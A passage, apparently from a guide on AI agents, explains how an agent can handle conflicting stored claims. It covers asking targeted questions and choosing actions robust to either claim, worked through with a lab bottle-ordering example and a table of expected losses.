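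Asking is best when someone has the missing fact and the answer could change what the agent does. The question should ask for that specific fact, as in "Does S take back unopened bottles?" Models need prompting to do this, since those that Yang and colleagues tested were better at recognizing a conflict than at asking a question that would resolve it.

Sometimes the agent can act without settling the conflict. Suppose it could order ten bottles, including four spares. If S refuses returns, the laboratory loses 100, and otherwise it loses nothing. If the agent instead orders six now and any others later, the laboratory pays an extra delivery charge of 10 whether or not S accepts returns.

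| Half-life of the policy | Chance that S refuses returns | Expected loss from ordering ten | Loss from ordering six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 65% | 65 | 10 |
| 720 days | 29% | 29 | 10 |

The small order is better with either half-life, and stays better unless the chance of a refusal is below 10%. The agent can place it today and leave both notes in the store. When every available action would do serious harm if one or the other claim were true, and nobody can find out in time which is true, the agent should hold off and give the person responsible both claims with the evidence for each.
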